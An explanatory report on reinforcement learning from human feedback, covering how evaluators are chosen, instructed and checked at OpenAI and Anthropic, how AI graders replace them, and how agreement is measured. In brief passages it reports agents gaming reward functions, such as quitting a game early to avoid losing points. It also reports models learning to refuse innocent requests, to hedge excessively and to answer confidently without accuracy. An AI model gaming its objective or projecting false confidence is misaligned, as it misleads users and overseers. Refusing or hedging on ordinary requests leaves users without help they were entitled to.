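# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the judgements of its evaluators

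## What RLHF is and what its evaluators judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains artificial intelligence systems using people's judgements of their behaviour instead of a hand-written measure of success. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known through language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People read a language model's answers and mark which are better, and further training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Researchers call these people labelers, annotators or raters; this report uses "evaluators" for all of them.

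An evaluator can only prefer the answer that seems better to her, and that depends on her beliefs about the answer's subject, good manners, and the person who asked. Those beliefs influence the finished model through her judgements.

### From predicting text to answering

A language model begins as a pretrained model, a network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. This training doesn't teach it to treat a question as something to answer rather than as text to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a model named InstructGPT, attributes some of the faults of its predecessor, GPT-3, to this training. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and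 evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like OpenAI's request may well appear in a list of similar lines on a web page, but it is useless as an answer. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using RLHF, began its reply with "People went to the moon". In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, called next-word prediction "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

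A pretrained model may produce the right answer and still answer badly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. The continuation starts with George W. Bush and then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training that included RLHF, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs name the right president, so the improvement is almost entirely in the rest of the text. The example cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because Lambert credits the basic question-and-answer format to an earlier stage of training by imitation, and credits RLHF with making such answers reliable, warm and engaging.

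### The procedure in outline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the sequence that Lambert treats as the canonical recipe. The recipe starts with a pretrained model, a set of prompts (the texts that users type in) and a team of evaluators. The evaluators first write good answers to some of the prompts, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator ranks them. Each ranking yields comparisons, which are judgements that one of two answers is better. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single score, higher for answers that evaluators would probably prefer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model answers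 new prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of the evaluators, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved model.

### Two accounts of the method, and its history

Ouyang and colleagues report one training effort at one company. They trained GPT-3 in three sizes and hired about forty contractors as evaluators. Most of their prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and over 96% of the prompts were in English. They acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their evaluators and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

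*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) takes a much wider view, covering the method in robotics, games and other control problems as well as text. In the second preprint version, of April 2024, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues state that language models are not their primary focus. The journal version (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* on 27 July 2025, has a section on language models but still covers control and robotics most fully. The survey is the better guide to the general theory of learning from feedback, but readers need Ouyang and colleagues for an account of what evaluators of written answers did.

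Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly, as any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a learning agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a designer has to write the reward function beforehand. This is hard to do well. It is unclear, for example, what number a household robot should maximise. Agents also exploit loopholes in the reward function, a failure known as reward hacking; some have left a game early to avoid losing points. Under RLHF, a person supplies the objective and refines it during training. The survey concentrates on work in which a reward model contains all the information about the objective and human feedback is "the only source of truth" about it. Learning from demonstrations alone is therefore outside its focus, although InstructGPT's training begins that way.

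If feedback literally defines the objective, then training has no standard by which a verdict could be wrong, and an evaluator who prefers a false answer makes falsehood part of the target. Designers do not usually think of it this way. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they tested truthfulness separately after training. But such aims enter the reward only through evaluators' verdicts.

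Letting people set the objective is an older idea than chatbots. Early systems such as TAMER took a person's feedback as a direct signal of how good an action was. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form to preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced independently in 2011. It inferred the objective from qualitative judgements, for instance that one stretch of behaviour is better than another, without anyone having to say by how much. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied this to deep neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People compared segments of an agent's play in Atari games and of simulated robots' movements, a network learned to predict reward from the comparisons, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues still called this preference-based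 reinforcement learning. The name RLHF came later, in work on language models from 2021 and 2022. Kaufmann and colleagues now use it for a wider family of methods that also use numerical ratings, corrections and comments in plain language.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues extended RLHF to language by training a reward model on people's choices among four continuations of a text. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons between pairs of summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues later applied the method to the wide range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the main risk of learning human preferences comes from this change of domain. Success in a control problem can be clearly defined, for example as using the least energy, so a person who compares two attempts is judging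 something that an instrument could check. Values in language are vaguer, but the optimisation methods stayed much the same.

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. Lambert groups it with supervised fine-tuning and a newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. This technique leaves evaluators, who now share their work with AI models, with fewer questions of correctness to judge, but it doesn't help with the many answers that no program can check.

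### Correctness and appropriateness

Evaluators of language models judge both the correctness and the appropriateness of an answer. An answer is correct if what it says is true or if it solves the task. It is appropriate if it suits the user and setting in its tone, the harm it avoids, and the requests it accepts or declines. Suppose a parent writes, "My daughter is six. Why does the Moon change shape? Give me something to tell her." Four possible answers show how a response can have one quality without the other.

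| | Fitting | Unfitting |
|---|---|---|
| True | The Moon is a ball, and the Sun lights up one side of it. As the Moon goes around us we see more of the bright side, and then less. | The illuminated fraction of the lunar disc varies with the phase angle, the angle at the Moon between the directions of the Sun and the Earth. |
| False | The Earth's shadow slides over the Moon a little more each night, like a blanket, and then it slides off again. | Lunar phases result from progressive occultation of the disc by the terrestrial umbra. Your daughter should know this by now. |

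(The Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses. It has nothing to do with the phases.)

Almost everyone would rank the true and fitting answer above the false and rude one. It is harder to choose between the accurate answer about the phase angle and the false but simpler one about the blanket. An evaluator who knows the astronomy may still pick the blanket answer because a child would at least follow it. Another may pick it because he thinks that the Earth's shadow causes the phases, so he sees no conflict between accuracy and clarity. The reward model learns the same thing from both evaluators because they chose the same answer.

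Ouyang and colleagues partly separated the two judgements. Evaluators rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and also answered yes-or-no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, made up information, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, or gave harmful advice. But the reward model learned from the rankings, which combine all of these considerations.

Appropriateness also proved hard to judge without knowing the setting. Early in the project, evaluators had to say whether an output was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because evaluators had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. A toxic paragraph does harm in a public chatbot but could be useful to someone training a program to detect toxicity. The narrower question about a customer assistant gives evaluators a setting, but it may not be the one the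 user was in.

Prompts differ in how far their answers can be judged for correctness. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with two poems about an optimistic goldfish that he obtained from two chatbots in 2025, which can only be judged on which is better. Much of InstructGPT's training used prompts closer to the poem request. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the comparison data, and question answering and classification about 18%, although open-ended writing can also contain many factual claims. Even when a right answer exists, evaluators do not have to find it to make a comparison. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, so all the answers may be wrong.

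### The beliefs behind a verdict

An evaluator who compares two answers to the parent's question draws on beliefs of at least five kinds.

- Beliefs about the facts concern what is true, or what solves the task. Someone who thinks that the Earth's shadow causes the phases will take the blanket answer for a correct one.
- Beliefs about what is fitting concern the tone, length and caution that suit the occasion. One evaluator finds the blanket charming, another thinks that it talks down to a child.
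- Beliefs about what the user meant concern the request behind the words. The parent may want lines to read aloud, or may want to understand the matter first and find her own words.
- Beliefs about what the designers want concern the standard that the evaluator is there to apply. She may enjoy a joke in an answer and still mark it down, because she takes the guidelines to ask for plainness.
- Beliefs about the model concern what it did to produce the answer and what it is able to do. An evaluator who supposes that the model consulted an astronomy text may let a claim pass that she would otherwise have looked up.

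Evaluators can misjudge what the user meant, because they are usually not the user. Ouyang and colleagues asked their evaluators to infer the intention of whoever wrote the prompt and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Many prompts state the task directly, but others only imply it, for example by giving two sample stories about a frog or the opening of one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator may read a prompt differently from how its author intended. She may then correctly judge how well a response performs a task that the user didn't request.

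An evaluator's idea of what the designers want comes partly from the designers. InstructGPT's evaluators used written instructions and their own best judgement, and OpenAI says researchers also guided them through feedback on particular examples and informal conversation. An evaluator's verdict therefore usually reflects both her own taste and her estimate of what someone else would approve. Two evaluators with the same taste can differ because they read the same instruction differently.

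An evaluator's preferences depend partly on what they believe a model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its goal by a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. An evaluator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but training on that preference can send the car over the edge if it drives imperfectly. The usual mathematical models of preference leave out these beliefs. They assume that people judge a stretch of behaviour either by the rewards collected along it or by how good each action would be for a flawless agent. Dandekar and colleagues propose instead that people judge each action by how well it would turn out for the agent they imagine. They argue that evaluators should aim for an accurate belief about what the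 agent can become through training. In their human study, changing participants' beliefs about an agent's capabilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. In simulated experiments, evaluators who assumed a perfect agent often produced worse results than those with more realistic expectations.

On the cliff road, the car may fail to copy the driving that the evaluator approved, and it may also drive badly after the approved stretch ends. The first risk also applies to language models, but the second usually doesn't, because in the standard set-up one prompt and one answer make up the whole episode. Suppose an evaluator compares a precise, confident answer about a rare disease with a general one that sends the user to a doctor. The precise answer happens to be right, and she prefers it, believing that the model knows medicine. If the model in fact has little such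 knowledge, verdicts like hers may teach it to answer confidently without making it accurate.

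## Choosing and instructing the evaluators

OpenAI influenced its evaluators' verdicts by choosing whom to hire and what to tell them. Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. Some of the customers' requests were controversial or sensitive, so the researchers wanted people who were alert to potentially harmful text and to the preferences of different demographic groups.

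### The screening test

Candidates took a test in four parts. First, they flagged prompts and answers likely to arouse strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political, and the researchers measured how often these flags matched their own. Candidates also ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. In a writing exercise, candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers marked each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI used this question to assemble a team that could recognise offence to many groups, because it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

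The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own labels in both flagging and ranking, and for an average writing mark of 6. They treated these figures as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

In three of the four parts, a candidate scored well by agreeing with the researchers. A candidate who flagged an insult the researchers had missed would lose marks. The test also dealt far more with appropriateness than with correctness. Factual errors could affect the rankings of overall quality, but no part specifically tested whether candidates could tell a true answer from a plausible false one. For this, OpenAI relied on the evaluators to recognise when they lacked the expertise to judge an item, and generally told them to skip such items.

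Nineteen members of the team, roughly half, answered a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, though none had a doctorate. Half were men and 44% were women. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%, while seven other nationalities had one respondent each. Ouyang and colleagues write that their evaluators came mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which fits these figures only if Bangladesh is counted as part of Southeast Asia.

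The InstructGPT researchers kept the team of evaluators small so that they could communicate closely with people who did the work full time. As a preliminary check on whether other evaluators shared the team's preferences, they hired more people from the same two vendors without screening them. The new evaluators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened team, so the preference evidently did not depend on passing the screening test. However, both groups came from the same labour market and may share tastes that other users lack.

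### What OpenAI told them

OpenAI trained new evaluators, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The researchers revised the instructions throughout the project, partly to remove inconsistencies and partly because they were still working out what they wanted to measure.

Ouyang and colleagues told evaluators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. In the final evaluations, they asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first, because "this is what we really care about". They did not use that order in training because a model that puts harmlessness first must sometimes refuse requests, and they had not decided when it should. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests too.

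Ouyang and colleagues published the instructions for their final evaluations, which define helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness mostly by example. A helpful answer responds to the question the user meant to ask and does not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer corrects false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she did not, rather than misleadingly reply that the matter is unclear. A harmless answer treats people with respect and gives no bad practical advice. When these aims conflict, the evaluator should usually rank the more truthful and harmless output higher. She may choose the other if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject is a high-stakes one such as medicine, law, therapy or a loan application. In borderline cases, she should choose the output she would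 rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help her.

The parent's question about the Moon shows the effect of the change of order. When labelling training data, an evaluator who knows that the blanket answer is false could still prefer it to the accurate one about the phase angle. In a final evaluation she should probably choose the accurate one, since naming the wrong cause is more than a slight departure from the truth. An evaluator who believes the blanket answer will choose it both times, because he sees no inaccuracy to weigh against it.

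The two orders also make it hard to judge the evaluators by the finished model. If InstructGPT states a falsehood, an evaluator may have failed to recognise similar falsehoods in training, or recognised them and put helpfulness first, as OpenAI had asked. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows the user's instruction even where this could cause harm. Training it on labels from evaluators who put helpfulness first would encourage this behaviour.

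OpenAI also told evaluators to reward "epistemic humility", the admission of uncertainty, which may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that no one could accurately predict it, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball before describing the likely outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that evaluators tended to reward hedged answers because of the instruction, and that the reward model learned this preference. They say that the effect of different instructions on the labels and on the model needs more study.

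### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues discuss whom they are aligning the model to. They start with the evaluators, whose preferences they describe as shaped by the instructions, by being paid and by who was paying. They also include the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases, and through them OpenAI as a whole. Customers had influence too, because their prompts determined what the evaluators judged. A customer's interests can differ from those of its users, for example if it wants a model that keeps them on its platform for as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI's customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, which biased it towards the company's own networks.

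Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences, and they think it impossible to satisfy everyone at once. We can learn from their account who had influence, but not whether an evaluator who disagrees with a researcher about an answer has made a mistake.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left much more to their evaluators. They wanted to test training techniques rather than prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let the evaluators interpret both words as they saw fit.

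The researchers recruited mainly experienced workers in the United States through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About twenty of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read those workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They conjectured that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its replies. They vetted further workers on Upwork with similarly light checks. Apart from banning a few people for very poor work, they did not screen for label quality. When they later compared the evaluators' choices with their own, the two agreed about 63% of the time, which they call poor compared with InstructGPT's rate.

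The evaluators' tasks also differed. InstructGPT's evaluators had to guess what a stranger wanted, while Anthropic's held their own conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn, so they knew what they had meant. Lambert notes, however, that it is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since they may favour a model that agrees with them. He credits the question to the researcher John Schulman.

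Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In one task, evaluators asked the model for help and chose the better reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful reply. The two qualities conflict so much that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. If evaluators are asked only about overall quality, each must decide alone how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

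The researchers told evaluators that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both honest and helpful. They expected little fact-checking, and the evaluators did little. They often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking. The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, they scored a fluent account of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance, although the account gave the total number of electors as 270. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.) Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed because people had written the test replies, whereas the models had been trained only on machine-written ones. The evaluators' inattention to facts is another plausible cause, but this example can't establish it.

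### Three roles for an evaluator

Whether 63% agreement with the researchers is a bad result depends on the evaluators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

An evaluator who extends the designers' judgement answers as she thinks they would if they had the time. If they disagree with her verdict, they have no reason to let it stand. An evaluator who provides evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, such as that an answer is false or that a community would find it offensive. Designers who disagree with her still have to take her verdict into account, since she may know something they don't. An evaluator with authority gives designers a reason to act because of whom she represents, whether or not her verdict matches any independent standard. Coyne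 likens a group of such evaluators to a small legislature.

No one gains authority merely by taking a job as a labeller. Coyne thinks evaluators can acquire it if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers consent to this. One objection is that the designers still set up the whole process and employ the people in it. Coyne replies that an organisation can delegate power to a body and then keep its distance, as governments do with independent agencies. Such an arrangement is therefore possible, but it doesn't follow that any company has made one, and Coyne grants that designers seldom consent explicitly.

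Each role needs its own recruitment, question wording and checks. The questions below adapt Coyne's sample wordings to the blanket answer about the Moon. The evidence role has two rows because knowing astronomy and knowing what parents think are different qualifications.

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Does this answer fit our company's policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or against other evaluators' |
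| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Against other evaluators' labels |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people attuned to the community | Would most parents think that this talks down to a child? | Neither comparison is suitable |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to tell children this? | Neither comparison is suitable |

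How designers can check evaluators' judgements depends on what the evaluators are meant to report. Disagreement suggests that some evaluators are wrong if they are all trying to report the same fact or the same company's policy. If they represent a divided public, their disagreement may accurately reflect public opinion, and discarding the dissenters would misrepresent it. Designers could still check whether the evaluators resemble that public.

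Coyne recommends choosing the evaluators' role by the kind of standard that applies. Whether a medication dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so designers should seek evidence from people who know. Whether song lyrics are offensive depends on a community's standards, so designers need evidence of those standards. An assistant's tone is largely for the company to decide, so evaluators can extend the designers' taste. Coyne would give evaluators authority over politically controversial matters, including whether a model should say who won the American election of 2020 or decline to answer. Who won has a correct answer, but whether the model should refuse to give it raises an issue of democratic legitimacy. Under this scheme, judgements of correctness usually call for evidence, while judgements of appropriateness may call for any of the three roles.

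Coyne also gives reasons that apply across these distinctions. When evaluators only extend the designers' judgement, the developer remains clearly responsible for the model's behaviour, but a few unelected people are in charge of a system that affects many others.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extending the designers' judgement, and its screening test supports this. He classes Anthropic's work as gathering evidence, citing the researchers' hope that the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. This second classification is harder to defend. The choices of about twenty workers in one country are weak evidence of a community's views, and also of the facts, since the workers weren't expected to check them. Bai and colleagues clearly declined to impose their own definitions, but it is less clear what they thought the evaluators' choices were evidence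 of.

### Pipelines that mix the roles

Coyne's main criticism is that companies give evaluators conflicting roles. A company cannot treat evaluators as independent representatives of the public while it screens them for agreement with its staff. Asking evaluators to extend the designers' judgement also tends to conflict with asking them for evidence of what is true or generally accepted, because the designers' views may differ from both.

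Coyne finds minor conflicts of this kind at both companies. OpenAI wanted evaluators to extend its own judgement, yet it tested their ability to flag sensitive speech and asked which groups they could do this for, as if they knew something the researchers did not. Anthropic relied on its evaluators' independent judgement, but it kept a channel on the workplace messaging service Slack where, by his account, researchers and evaluators discussed hard cases.

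These examples only weakly support the charge. OpenAI scored the flagging test against its researchers' own labels, which is how one would look for people to extend the researchers' judgement. Bai and colleagues describe the Slack channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. For example, workers reported that one version of the model was slow to use, and the researchers raised the pay for working with it. The channel would compromise the evaluators' independence only if researchers also used it to tell them how to judge.

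OpenAI's question about cultural groups suggests a search for evidence, but Coyne's own theory seems to allow for it. He accepts that designers may want evaluators to apply a standard other than the designers' own, such as a community's sense of what is offensive. An evaluator who knows that community then both gives evidence and carries out the designers' wishes. Coyne says that no workable mixture of these roles explains Ouyang and colleagues' choice of evaluators, but this one appears to, since they wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different groups. It does not justify requiring 75% agreement with the designers on flagging. Designers who want knowledge they lack should select people for that knowledge, and a test of agreement with themselves may exclude the people who have it.

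Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's point that people have two reasons to comply with a jury's verdict: juries tend to find the truth, and their members are chosen at random. Designers could have both kinds of reason to follow evaluators' judgements, provided evaluators can seek the right answer and represent other people at the same time.

Coyne also blames vague instructions. He quotes InstructGPT's statement that the evaluator's job is to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An evaluator who reads this may apply company policy, her own standards or her community's, and Coyne expects the labels to be a jumble of all three. The quotation comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, so it is not direct evidence about the labels that trained the reward model. The definitions and rules around it also remove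 some of the vagueness. All nineteen people who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do, but people can find a task clear and still understand it differently. For example, one evaluator might rely on her own taste by asking which answer she would rather receive, while another might ask in the chat room and get the researchers' preference.

Coyne worries most about the consequences for responsibility. If a company announces that experts or the public decided how its model should behave, but its own staff corrected their verdicts, it appears to have passed on the blame for any harm while keeping control. Ouyang and colleagues largely escape this criticism because they say openly that the model reflects the researchers' preferences.

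Coyne proposes dividing the evaluators' task into separate questions and choosing, instructing and checking a group of people for each. Anthropic's two datasets were a modest step in this direction. Coyne's approach costs more, and someone must still decide how much weight to give each group's verdicts when they conflict. Coyne answers that a single overall score already contains a hidden weighting of this kind, and that designers must choose one of the three roles for that decision too. The first point is a good one, but the second means that designers face the same choice again, this time about the weighting.

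### Who evaluates in 2026

Outsiders know much less about current evaluators than about InstructGPT's. In the September 2026 edition, Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. No developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. A developer usually buys the data from a vendor, which organises the workers. The two sides agree on long documents covering priorities and unusual cases, and the vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A small contract may cost around $500,000. The early batches serve partly to correct misunderstandings, and buyers can expect to discard more of them than of later batches. OpenAI's researchers answered their evaluators'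 questions in a chat room, but a team that buys data has to communicate through the vendor, so its written instructions matter more.

Some of this work requires specialists. Demand for labelling in mathematics or coding is so high that developers must book it weeks ahead. Lambert writes that as models have improved, human work has shifted towards tasks at the limit of the models' abilities and towards establishing the correct answers used to test them. This work provides what Coyne would call evidence about facts, and a screening test like InstructGPT's would be a poor way to find people for it.

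Users also judge answers. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have buttons for approval and disapproval. Companies may train on these judgements or only use them to compare models. Midjourney, which makes images from text, uses its customers' choices among several pictures for further training. Users know what they wanted and judge by their own taste, without instructions. They are less able to judge correctness, since people often ask a question because they don't know the answer.

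The largest change is that AI models now do much of the grading. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the best-known form of the method, in which a model applies written principles. Lambert describes two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle from a list called the constitution, and revises it. After several rounds with different principles, the prompt and the last revision become an example for the model to imitate. In the second stage, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. These choices replace human comparisons, and RLHF then continues as usual.

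People still wrote the principles for this procedure, and Anthropic used human judgements of helpfulness to train the models it started from. Coyne sees the choice of principles as a way of extending the designers' judgement. When the grading model assesses whether an answer encourages violence, for example, it draws on what it learned about those words from its pretraining text, and Coyne regards this as a kind of evidence about their meaning. If so, the evidence comes from a large number of writers whom nobody selected or instructed. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative writes the principles in place of the designers.

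Developers have since made the written criteria more specific by using rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for one prompt, and a model grades the answers against them. If a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric may require exactly five, each from a different culture, and favour engaging language. A model often writes the rubric too. For science questions, it may work from a reference answer, and any mistake in that answer can end up in the criteria.

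Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. A grading model can make the same error throughout a dataset, whereas different people's errors may partly cancel out. The claim about human bias needs some qualification, because Lambert himself warns that people reward flattery and length. A team that shares one set of instructions can also share an error, as InstructGPT's hedging may illustrate.

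Leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some studies get the best results by sending difficult items to people and the rest to a model. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of the judgements behind the latest systems came from people and what share from models. Lambert also leaves open whether professional evaluators apply the preferences they are given or their own.

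## Collecting judgements and measuring agreement

Once a developer has found its evaluators, it must decide what form their judgements should take. An evaluator could score one answer, choose between two, rank several, rewrite a poor answer or comment on it in her own words. These forms differ in how much information they carry and how much effort they require.

### Forms of feedback

An evaluator who scores each answer on its own needs a consistent sense of what, say, 5 out of 7 means. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people who judge a single output tend to compare it with the behaviour they have come to expect. The same answer may therefore score lower as the model improves.

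A comparison avoids this problem because the evaluator judges each answer against the other. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are less biased and more consistent than scores, but each one provides little information. If an evaluator prefers the blanket answer about the Moon, her choice doesn't show whether she liked its short sentences, its image or its explanation, so a reward model may learn to reward the wrong feature. Some designers therefore let evaluators state how strongly they prefer an answer. Others let them mark a tie, which training usually treats as an equal chance of preferring either answer.

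A ranking yields several comparisons at once, though it takes more thought. Ziegler and colleagues noted in their early work on language that it also saves reading time, because the evaluator has to understand the prompt only once. Kaufmann and colleagues cite one test by Askell and colleagues in which ranking worked better than choosing between two answers.

Corrections show what a better answer would contain, but the evaluator must be able to produce that answer. Free text is the most flexible form of feedback because an evaluator can explain what is wrong and suggest a change. The developer must then turn the evaluator's comments into something a model can learn from, for example by extracting their sentiment or having a language model interpret them.

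The best form of feedback depends partly on the evaluators. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people act almost perfectly, but comparisons are better when people are more error-prone. For example, someone who couldn't explain the Moon's phases might still recognise the better of two explanations. Since tired people make more mistakes, the best form of feedback could change during a working day.

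The form of the judgements can also change the preferences that researchers find. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found significant disagreement between preferences inferred from ratings and those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI evaluators.

### InstructGPT's labelling task

For each prompt, an InstructGPT evaluator saw four to nine outputs. She rated the quality of each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged her to rank outputs of similar quality as ties.

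Ouyang and colleagues list eleven yes-or-no questions. Three concern how well the output performs the task: whether it fails to follow the instruction, satisfies any explicit constraint, or contains a "hallucination". The other eight, which mostly concern appropriateness, cover whether the output is inappropriate for a customer assistant, contains sexual or violent content, encourages violence or self-harm, denigrates a protected class, gives harmful advice, or expresses an opinion or a moral judgement.

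Ouyang and colleagues use "hallucination" only for invented information in closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where the output should draw only on the text supplied. Evaluators can check for this by reading the text, but closed-domain tasks made up only about a fifth of the prompts in the reward model's training data. Under this definition, none of the questions covers whether an answer to an open question is true. The blanket answer follows the parent's instruction, suits a customer assistant and contains nothing offensive. An evaluator who noticed that it was false could record this only in its score and rank.

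Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings and used the scores and yes-or-no answers to compare finished models. A ranking of four outputs contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 training prompts produced roughly ten times as many comparisons. They dropped ties, so judging two outputs "equally good" had no effect on the reward model.

The comparisons from one ranking are not independent evidence. An evaluator who places A above B and B above C has automatically placed A above C, whereas three separate choices might have contradicted one another. A single mistake can also affect several comparisons. If the evaluator wrongly ranks a false answer first out of nine, that answer wins all eight of its comparisons.

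### One evaluator for most comparisons

About forty people worked on the InstructGPT dataset, but mostly on different items, rather than voting as a panel on each answer. Ouyang and colleagues write in their limitations section that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, because more labels would have cost more.

For most comparisons, then, one person's beliefs determined the label. If the parent's question had gone to the evaluator who thinks that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, nobody else would normally have seen his ranking. Other evaluators could offset his mistake only through their judgements on similar prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelling examples several times could reveal where evaluators disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to suit them all. The agreement rates they report must come from the smaller number of items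 that more than one person judged.

### What 72.6% agreement means

The evaluators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group of held-out evaluators, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite the 73% agreement among the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues call the agreement among their own evaluators "quite high" for such a complex task, but they say elsewhere in the paper that the evaluators disagree on many examples.

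The held-out evaluators may have had the higher agreement rate because they judged easier pairs. People agree more often when one answer is clearly better, so an agreement rate depends on the outputs as well as the evaluators.

It also depends on luck, since two evaluators who tossed coins would agree on half of all comparisons. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, therefore advise researchers to report chance-corrected measures instead of percentages. The usual correction subtracts the chance rate from the observed rate and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

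(0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.45

A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. This simple version assumes two equally likely verdicts and ignores ties. For a full analysis, Kraus and Kroll recommend Krippendorff's alpha when not every evaluator sees every item, as with InstructGPT.

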